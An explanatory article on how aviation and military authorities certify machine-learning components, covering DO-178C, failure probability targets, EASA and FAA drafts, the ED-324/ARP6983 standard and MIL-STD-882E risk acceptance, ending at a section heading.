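# Certification of machine-learning systems for safety-critical aviation and defence use

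## How aircraft systems are approved, and why machine learning is difficult to approve

Certification in aviation is a public authority's acceptance that an aircraft, or a change to one, meets the safety requirements that apply to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Armed forces have their own authorities. Over about four decades, these bodies and the aircraft industry have developed a method for judging software as part of an aircraft. Machine learning fits this method badly because the method relies on tracing each requirement to the instructions that fulfil it. In a conventional program, an engineer writes those instructions, but a machine-learning model takes its behaviour from examples.

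The uses under discussion are fairly modest. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA considers a system that guides a landing from camera images, another that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot, and a third that predicts climb and descent rates for air traffic control. The user is typically a licensed pilot or controller who knows nothing about machine learning. An authority therefore has to be satisfied with both the model and the user's ability to use it safely.

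### What an approval certifies

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) treats every form of certification as the scrutiny of an argument that uses evidence about a system to justify claims about its safety. For a new aircraft type, the authority first settles the certification basis, which consists of the applicable regulations and any special conditions. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, then proposes a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the aircraft meets those requirements. The applicant does the work and supplies the evidence, and the authority decides whether it is enough.

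The approval covers a product in a stated use. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the systems of large aeroplanes, ties the evidence to an aeroplane that is built to the approved design and operated and maintained by approved procedures. If the same equipment is installed in another aircraft, or if crews or mechanics follow different procedures, the old evidence may no longer cover it.

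Testing is narrower than certification. A flight test shows what one aircraft did on the days it flew, while certification must also cover conditions that were never flown, including those in which parts of the aircraft have already failed. A manufacturer's own assurance may contain the same tests and analyses as an application for certification, but it involves no outside party that sets the requirements and can refuse approval. In practice the distinction is less clear, because the FAA, as Rushby described it, leaves much of the oversight of software to engineers whom it approves but whom the companies employ. Rushby saw some merit in this arrangement, since those engineers may know the system better than an external reviewer would.

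The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines. According to Rushby, it has no provision for certifying software in isolation, because many hazards arise where supposedly separate systems interact. In one incident, the slats on the front of the wing retracted during take-off because of false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched. A supplier therefore cannot sell a "certified" neural network, but at most one with evidence that an aircraft manufacturer may use in its own application for certification.

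### Failure conditions and probability targets

The safety argument for a large aeroplane starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked incorrectly. An effect on the aircraft or the people in it that one or more failures cause is called a failure condition. The more severe the effect, the rarer it must be. Engineers express this rarity as an average probability per flight hour, which is the number of occurrences they predict over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

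| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to work reliably; a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
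| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

These targets are orders of magnitude. The FAA is prepared to accept a calculated value within a factor of two of the target for a major condition, and within a factor of three for the two most severe classes. It also treats an acceptable value as only part of the evidence, to be considered alongside engineering judgement. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, regardless of the calculated probability.

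Rushby gives two derivations of the 10⁻⁹ figure. The first supposes that a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 such conditions, and none of them should occur in the life of the fleet. The allowance for each is therefore about one in 10⁷ × 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second derivation starts from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of those due to systems. That is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and dividing it among the same 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ again. The first set of assumptions is now out of date, because fleets run to thousands of aircraft that fly more hours, but the figure has not changed.

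Engineers calculate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from the failure rates of parts rather than observing it directly. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, the first of which can go undetected for a time. If the first failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present at any moment, and the second occurs about once in a million hours, the combination has a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

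### Why software has no failure rate

That arithmetic suits parts that wear out. Software does not corrode or fatigue, as an article from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) points out, and it has no manufacturing variation that a safety factor could absorb. A design error is present in every copy from the start and has an effect only with particular inputs. There is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of such errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Duplication does not help much either, because two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

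Engineers could once test simple equipment in every state, but a complex system has too many states to test or even list. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance instead of exhaustive testing. Development assurance consists of planned activities that find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The assurance level, from A to E, indicates how strict these activities must be and depends on the worst failure condition to which the part could contribute. ARP4754, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International, covers development of the aircraft and its systems. Within those systems, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware, both published by the standards body RTCA.

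Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives in DO-178C at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. The levels differ more in how many objectives require independence, meaning a check by someone other than the developer: 33 at level A, 21 at B and 8 at C. The same table lists 10⁻⁹ beside level A. This rate, one failure in a billion hours, applies to the failure condition in the aircraft, not to the software. Nobody has shown that level A software fails that rarely, and DO-178C contains no step that would show it.

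Rushby calls this a conundrum. The targets are rates, while the evidence is about correctness, and the higher levels merely demand more of it. Why should more evidence of correctness make failures rarer? His answer, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, uses the probability that a program is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program does not fail, so

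P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on extensive random testing to keep its probability of failure below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubted that this process achieves anything like 10⁻⁹. From incidents involving software with far fewer than a billion hours of use, he put the real failure rate at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, the development process accounts for about 10⁻⁴. The inputs are rough, and the calculation does not properly distinguish failures per hour from failures per use, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify what an assurance level achieves.

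### One function through DO-178C

Suppose a computer balances the fuel between an aircraft's two wings. The hazard assessment finds that a severe imbalance could make the aircraft uncontrollable, so the software is level A. Developers then follow the order listed in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014): requirements, design, code and integration, checked by reviews, tests and coverage analysis.

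The system requirement might be to keep the difference in fuel between the wings below 300 kg. Engineers refine it until a programmer can implement it without guessing. The result might be "The left transfer valve shall open when the left tank holds at least 200 kg more than the right, the transfer pump's status is healthy, and the left tank is above its minimum." In code this becomes one "if" statement with three conditions. A trace record links the requirement and those lines of code in both directions. Engineers can then find requirements that have not been implemented, as well as code that has no requirement and whose purpose somebody has to explain.

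Engineers write the tests from the requirement, not from the code. A normal case sets the difference at 250 kg and checks that the valve opens. A robustness case feeds in an input that should never occur, such as a negative fuel quantity. The engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised and which parts. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For three conditions joined by "and", four of the eight possible combinations are enough, one with every condition true and three that each make a different condition false.

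Rushby finds three purposes in this measure. It forces applicants to test thoroughly and to write detailed requirements, because tests based on vague requirements would never reach every branch. It also exposes code that no requirement explains. DO-178C allows an applicant to substitute another method that serves the intent of an objective, but most of these intents are unwritten, so a new technique may serve one purpose and miss the other two.

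A few tests can represent millions of inputs because a reviewer can read the code and see, for example, that differences of 250 kg and 260 kg take the same path through it. The process is good at checking code but weaker at catching wrong requirements. According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened years after he wrote, fit this pattern. The flight-control software was designed to act on a single sensor, and in each crash it pushed the nose down because that sensor was faulty.

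### What a trained model is

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, defines a machine-learnt model as a mathematical formula that results from applying a learning algorithm to data. The usual example is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. An engineer chooses the number of layers and the learning procedure, which then sets the parameters from the data.

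A network that finds runways in camera images would be trained on images in which people have marked the runway. The algorithm compares the network's output with the marks, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to build the model, the validation set to help tune it, and the test set to measure how well the finished model does on images it has not seen. The test result matters most because a network can do very well on its training images and badly on new ones. The developers also state an operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, such as certain runways, in daylight, below a given angle of approach.

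Agogino and colleagues consider only static, or frozen, models, whose parameters do not change in service. Freezing ensures that the model in service is the one the authority examined, but the difficulties described below still apply.

### Which steps lose their meaning

In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set out these difficulties in a statement of concerns, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee was formed two years earlier and grew to more than 500 engineers and researchers, including people from the FAA and EASA. It examined the existing standards for software, hardware and systems to establish how and why applicants could not rely on them for machine learning. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in Aviation Week, reported that the committee found those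 standards inadequate and concluded that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. The committee has since worked on its own standard for machine learning.

In a later presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee summarised the gap between conventional engineering and machine learning as three differences. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can follow and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model. Source code traces to functional requirements, but the detailed design that the machine produces does not.

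The first difficulty is with requirements. "Locate the runway" is a good requirement for a system, but nobody can refine it into rules about pixels that a programmer could implement without guessing, as was possible for the fuel valve. If anyone could, there would be little reason to train a network. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by leading members of the committee from Airbus and Thales, makes the same point with pedestrian detection.

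A neural network's behaviour cannot be traced to requirements in the usual way. The program that runs the network is short and ordinary. It multiplies, adds and loops, and a team could develop it under DO-178C without much trouble. But the same program could run a network that finds runways or one that finds pedestrians. The parameters determine which it finds. They may number in the millions, and no single parameter can be traced to a requirement.

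DO-178C has a category for data that shape a program's behaviour, called the parameter data item, and a step to verify such items. The FAA lists the category among the additions in version C. This helps with part of the problem, because an engineer can check that the file on the aircraft holds exactly the weights that training produced. But the engineer has nothing to check an individual weight against, whereas each number in a table of fuel-tank dimensions can be checked against the tank.

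Structural coverage works even less well. The network performs essentially the same operations on every image, so a few images may be enough to execute every line and branch of the program. The applicant could report full coverage and have learned almost nothing about what the network does in haze or with snow on the runway. The measure therefore serves none of the three purposes that Rushby found in it. It does not ensure thorough testing or lead to more detailed requirements, and it does not reveal unwanted behaviour, because that behaviour can lie in the parameters rather than in the lines of code.

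Tests provide weaker evidence about a network than about conventional code. Engineers could read the fuel valve's code and see that it treats nearby inputs the same way. A small change to an image, however, can produce quite a different output from a network, and Gabreau and colleagues listed detecting abnormal or deliberately misleading inputs among the open problems. A test on one image is therefore direct evidence only about that image, and any conclusion about other images is statistical and depends on the test set resembling what the aircraft will encounter.

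A network that misses the runway in one test image out of a thousand is known to be imperfect, so the first factor in Rushby's inequality, the probability of imperfection, is 1. The aviation argument that imperfection is unlikely therefore no longer applies, and the safety case must rest entirely on the measured failure rate, as it does for nuclear protection software. The committee seems to accept this, since its 2025 presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. But showing that the failure rate is low enough for the more severe failure conditions takes an enormous number of tests.

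If nobody can write down what a runway looks like, the labelled images become part of the specification. Gabreau and colleagues called this a paradigm shift and left open how far it should go. If the data set is the specification, no one can call it wrong, because there is nothing to compare it with. For example, if the images include no wet runways at night, the model may match its data perfectly and still be unfit for an airline that lands in those conditions. Someone therefore has to state separately, at the system level, which conditions the data must cover, and check the images against that statement. Most flight software failures already come from wrong requirements, and machine learning puts more of the requirements into a form that is harder to review.

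### The crew as a safeguard

An applicant may want to rely on the pilot to correct the model's errors, and the FAA allows some credit for crew action in the safety analysis if certain conditions are met. The applicant must verify that the system actually gives the indication the crew relies on, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. As with software, the analysis assigns no failure rate to people, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. Instead, the analysis may assume the crew takes the action if the indication is recognisable and the workload tolerable.

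A failed pump sets off a warning, but a neural network that places the runway 40 metres to the left of its true position does not, unless the designers have added a separate check. Every component is healthy, and the wrong output has the same form as a correct one. Without such a check, the pilot has to notice the error from other evidence, such as the view outside or another instrument.

An explanation of the output might help, but explainability is itself a difficulty, the last that Gabreau and colleagues described. Models work by correlation, whereas an explanation has to give causes, and the applicant would also have to prove that the explanation is correct. Different people also need different explanations, since a data scientist or an accident investigator can spend weeks on a single output, while a qualified pilot with no knowledge of machine learning has a few seconds on final approach.

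## Civil aviation authorities: the rules in force and the drafts

Neither EASA nor the FAA yet has a rule in force written for machine learning in aircraft. As of December 2026, applicants must meet the general airworthiness requirements that apply to any aircraft system. Almost everything the two authorities have written specifically about machine learning is a plan, guidance or a consultation draft. In September, EASA (2026) listed its own documents for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the timetable for the planned industry standard and is the web page of the committee responsible for it.

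| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| European and US airworthiness regulations | In force | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Act in force since August 2024, with phased application | Indirect: it binds the people who write aviation rules |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Final, March 2024 | Guidance, unless EASA writes it into the terms of a project |
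| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | None yet |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | None yet |
| EASA's second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | None yet |
| FAA roadmap | Final, July 2024 | Statement of principles and plans |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | None until an authority accepts it |

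### Europe's guidance and proposed rules

EASA decided to write general guidance before it approved any system. It published a roadmap in 2020 and revised it in 2023. The plan begins with research and first guidance, followed by a consolidation phase that includes the rulemaking. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates this phase to 2024–2027.

The main result so far is EASA's concept paper, which runs to 283 pages in Issue 2. It consists largely of objectives for the applicant and the means of compliance EASA expects to accept. Issue 1 covered systems that assist a person, and Issue 2 added systems that share a task with a person. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 comparison by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives several of the objectives, including one to quantify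 how well a model's performance carries over to data it was not trained on.

The concept paper is not binding by itself. Its objectives become binding on a particular project when EASA turns them into a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that the ordinary requirements were not written to cover. According to its 2023 roadmap, EASA was already doing this in certification projects.

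The EU AI Act gave EASA a reason to go further. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law, to require that future aviation rules on AI safety components take the Act's requirements into account. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet them through aviation certification rather than a separate procedure under the Act.

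EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", EASA's term for the combination of technical assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA adopts these specifications itself, while the European Commission adopts the regulations above them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two steps. The notice covers systems that assist people or work with them, and models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) or find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning).

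Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article with statements from EASA, training companies and pilots, describes the draft's requirements. An applicant would have to assess the risks before seeking approval, define the operational domain, and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. Once the system is in service, the organisation responsible would have to track measurable performance indicators and keep records that investigators can use. Models would not be allowed to learn during operation. At first, EASA would also limit how severe the consequences of a model's failure may be.

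The draft does not yet connect these specifications to the rules that aviation organisations follow every day, but the second proposal is meant to. In what appear to be the terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA lists the regulations it may amend, including those on pilots' and controllers' licences, air traffic management, aerodromes and information security. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07 or issued the second proposal. The draft indicates to applicants what EASA is likely to want, but its wording may change.

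Guidance on other techniques is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) called it the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

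Generative models, such as large language models, are not in that list of additions, and EASA does not seem to have drafted requirements specifically for them. In September EASA still listed large language models as an emerging technology to discuss at its annual AI conference. A company that wanted such a model to advise a flight crew would probably have to negotiate most of its means of compliance from scratch.

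### What pilots objected to

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, says in a statement in the Halldale article that people must remain the only decision-makers in safety-critical work, and warns against rules that could seem to grant AI even limited operational authority. This conflicts with EASA's approach, because the draft covers some systems that decide or act automatically while a person oversees them. Taken literally, the ECA's position is also stricter than present practice, since an ordinary autopilot acts on its own while the crew watches it.

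The ECA also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can follow, unsuitable. EASA agrees that AI should meet the same safety targets. But a neural network cannot pass if the standards also require the same methods, including a trace from every requirement to the code. The association adds that a system at the edge of its operational domain may stop giving answers, or may produce a made-up one without warning the user.

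Recordings of real flights are useful training material, and the ECA also says companies should use pilots' data only with their collective consent, for the system originally certified, and with compensation. De Vos (2026) reported in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* that the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations joined the ECA in a position paper on keeping AI under human control.

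EASA has not yet issued its formal replies. In its statements to Halldale, it emphasises the limit on severity, the ban on learning in service, and explanations that help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene. These measures address the worry about losing control, but they do not settle whether a model may decide anything by itself. EASA's statements do not mention compensation.

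### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. It set out its principles in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. The existing regulations for aircraft systems state what a system must achieve and leave engineers to decide how to build it, and the FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for frozen models. It wants new methods only where existing ones fail, and it accepts that the software and hardware standards fail on traceability.

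The roadmap separates "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system is frozen. Its manufacturer may collect data in service and train a better version, but each version needs its own safety assurance before use. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can examine each version in advance. The FAA would have to approve the learning process itself, and it thought this might need new regulations, for example on repeated certification. It gave such systems low priority and expected them to remain a research subject for more than three years. For learned systems whose failure would have severe effects, it thought methods agreed with other authorities might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 at the earliest.

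Another principle is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA will not describe it as a copilot or crew member, and the roadmap avoids references to trust in AI. Talking about a machine as a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible for its errors, and the FAA holds the designer responsible. It may also lead a pilot to expect the system to fail as a person does, or to respond to argument. The FAA wants pilots to have a solid understanding of the system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions, as with any other automation.

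The roadmap excludes the ethical use of AI from its scope because the FAA's authority covers safe flight, not wider effects on society. However, one of its principles includes attention to ethical considerations that may affect safety. For example, if a system that monitors pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others, the FAA would treat this as a safety defect, and the designer would have to show that the system works for all pilots.

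The FAA planned to follow the roadmap with more specific documents. A policy statement, due in draft by the end of 2024, would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early. A memo, due at the same time, would list points to settle in each project. Position papers on particular uses were to follow in early 2026, and advisory circulars at an unspecified date. The FAA does not appear to have published any of them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report on work that ended in September 2024, recommends AI-specific standards and certification processes to regulators but sets no requirements for applicants.

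Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. The contrast is fair but easy to overstate, because EASA also learned from projects. Before publishing its first concept paper, EASA wrote two reports, totalling more than 200 pages, with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft. Both authorities want to start with frozen models in less critical functions, and neither relaxes its safety requirements for functions that use machine learning.

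EASA and the FAA differ most clearly in how they treat the user. EASA is writing human-factors requirements specifically for AI, and has told other authorities that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The FAA would apply its ordinary human-factors rules to the interaction between crew and system unless AI brings a risk that other automation does not. The European drafts should therefore produce more evidence about the interface for a licensed pilot with no knowledge of machine learning. The advantage of the American approach is that its rules are already in force and the FAA has long experience applying them.

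### The industry standard

Both authorities take part in the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, whose machine-learning standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. After publication, each authority would still have to recognise the standard as a means of compliance. If both did, an applicant could follow one process for both authorities, as happens with DO-178C for conventional software.

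The committee has missed its earlier target of June 2026. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December, and the committee next meets on 7 December. The target for reports with worked use cases and supporting information is June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without examples.

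The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and it excludes the most critical functions, information security and human factors. The committee is preparing separate reports on the last two. An applicant could therefore meet every objective in the standard without having any evidence that a crew can use the system safely.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report reservations from both authorities. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. It also wants the text to remain valid for air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover a model's whole development, and reflect a wide range of industry practice.

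The FAA's concern is more fundamental. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how a model was developed and too little on the model that will fly. In meetings with industry it has described six properties for which an applicant should set requirements and then supply evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it;
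- expected error in use, as a statistical measure;
- the level of confidence in the output, also as a statistical measure;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

A network that makes errors in testing is known to be imperfect, so the evidence has to include measurements of the finished model. But only records of the development process can show where the test data came from. EASA's concept paper also requires measured performance on independent data. An applicant who wants approval from both authorities should plan to supply both measurements and process records, and Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to develop components that can meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter.

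### How a project gets approved meanwhile

Without a general rule, the applicant and the authority settle the requirements for each project in writing. The FAA does this in an issue paper, which sets out a certification question that the usual guidance does not answer, both parties' positions, and the solution they agree on. The European counterpart is the certification review item. Either document may record an agreed means of compliance. Where the regulations themselves have a gap, the authority can add a special condition.

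Collins Aerospace used this approach for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude, but it needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The company chose this function as a trial because it only gives advice and the consequences of an error are minor.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the sources and preparation of the training data, the training procedure, and test results on accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then worked out how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations and recorded the result in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Kyle Ford of Collins said at an industry panel that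 the work with the FAA took more than a year and was meant to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The arrangement suits a new technology because an authority can adapt the evidence it requires to one function without making a rule for all of them. But each agreement takes time, and the next applicant may not be able to learn from it. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses, run joint pilot projects, and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. They warn that companies may otherwise have to do the certification work twice, which could make some uses of machine learning too expensive to pursue.

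A bill before the U.S. Congress would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process, relying on industry standards as far as possible and turning recurring questions into stable policy. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that the bill had support from both parties in both houses. The bill is mainly about new types of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, but a better process would also help applicants with machine-learning systems. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

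### Which learned functions have approval

There appears to be no public record of either authority certifying an aircraft function that runs on a trained neural network. The Collins agreement comes closest. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present it as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. However, the FAA approved only a means of compliance, and a product still has to be shown to comply with it. The function is also only level D, so the agreement leaves open the harder question of how to show that a network fails rarely enough for a function whose failure would be more serious.

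In Europe, the expected date of the first approval has slipped repeatedly. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would allow a first certification in 2025. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick, 2024) reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for PilotEye, a camera system that uses a neural network to recognise objects such as other aircraft. Later, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) named a runway-overrun warning system as the likely first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then gave early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detector, according to *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* (CAPA). EASA does not appear to have announced an approval of either system since.

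ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance systems, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA describes its risk models as a product of machine learning, but engineers produced its decision tables by computer optimisation over a probabilistic model of how aircraft meet, not by training a network on labelled examples. Software looks up values in these fixed tables during flight. Whether ACAS X counts as a learned function depends on how broadly one defines machine learning, but it offers little precedent for a network that has to recognise a runway in a camera image.

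## Military authorities: airworthiness, weapons review and operational testing

Civil certification does not apply to most military aircraft, so armed forces approve their own, through several decisions rather than a single certificate for the whole system. In the United States, a weapon that uses machine learning may need four separate decisions, on airworthiness, accident risk, the weapon itself and its performance in realistic use. A system can pass one and fail another. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might fly well but attack the wrong vehicle, a problem its airworthiness evidence would not reveal.

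| Decision in the United States | Who decides | Main evidence | Who may accept the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | The service's airworthiness authority | Compliance with criteria drawn from MIL-HDBK-516C | Service officials, more senior as the risk rises |
| System safety | The programme manager, up to the service's acquisition chief | Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E | The same officials, according to the level of risk |
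| Weapons and autonomy | Military lawyers; for many autonomous weapons, also three senior defence officials | Legal analysis, design and test results | The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review, but not the legal one, in urgent need |
| Operational test | Service test agencies run the trials; an independent office judges the major ones | Trials by typical users in realistic conditions | The official who approves production or fielding |

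The applicant and the authority are less separate in military certification than in civil aviation. In the US military, the applicant is usually a programme office, the team that buys and manages the system, and the authority belongs to the same department. Independence therefore depends on how the department divides the work and whether it staffs the offices that check that work.

### Airworthiness

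The US military's airworthiness criteria are in MIL-HDBK-516C, a 527-page handbook. It covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to GlobalSpec's entry for *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). A programme office selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft, adapts them where necessary and agrees the result with the airworthiness authority. The agreed criteria form the certification basis, as in civil aviation.

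The handbook has chapters on crew systems, system safety, software, and the fitting of weapons. The weapons chapter covers effects on the aircraft, such as whether a missile leaves the wing without striking it. It does not cover whether the missile goes to the right place.

The handbook dates from 2014, so its software chapter was written for conventional programs. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to programme offices, focuses on adapting that chapter when AI supports a safety-critical function. This closely resembles the FAA's use of issue papers.

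Military authorities can clear a prototype to fly over an empty test range, at certain speeds and heights, and widen the limits as evidence accumulates. This option is less useful to an airline. If nobody is on board or lives below, a crash costs money but probably kills no one. Weak evidence about a model may therefore be enough to clear that flight, but not a flight over a town.

### Who may accept a known risk

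MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, ranks each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The loss of an expensive uncrewed aircraft can therefore count as catastrophic even if it hurts nobody. Probability ranges from "frequent" to "improbable", and severity and probability together determine whether the risk is high, serious, medium or low.

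Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition executive. A representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

The standard's suggested probabilities are for the life of one item, whereas the civil targets are per flight hour. A catastrophic hazard with a probability just under 10⁻³ over an aircraft's life counts as "remote" and its risk as serious, so a programme executive officer may accept it. If the aircraft flies 8,000 hours in its life, that probability is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, roughly 125 times the civil limit of 10⁻⁹. Programmes can set stricter targets, and many hazards will be much rarer. But the standard allows a named official to accept a level of risk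 at which a civil authority would have to refuse approval.

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers assess software risk by combining the severity of a mishap with a software control category, instead of estimating probability from past failures. The category describes how much the software can do before a person or another device can intervene. Together, severity and category give an index that sets how much analysis and testing the software needs. The table shows the index for a mishap that could be catastrophic.

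| Software control category | What the software does | Index | What the team must analyse, besides testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance of a planned intervention | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to act; or displays information on which the operator must act at once | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
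| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4, influential | Gives safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no bearing on safety | 5 | Nothing further |

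A neural network that steers an aircraft in close formation would have index 1, which requires analysis of the code, even though a network's behaviour is determined by its weights. If a team has not completed the work for index 1, the standard requires the team to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The acquisition executive then decides whether to accept that risk. A lack of evidence therefore does not necessarily stop a military programme, as it would a civil one, but a more senior official has to accept the risk.

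The categories also give programmes a reason to describe a model as advisory, because the same network needs far less analysis in category 4 than in category 1. The reduced analysis is reasonable if the operator has other information and time to use it. But an officer who sees only the network's conclusion and has 20 seconds to act on it provides much less protection than the reduced analysis depends on.

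### Britain and the rest of Europe

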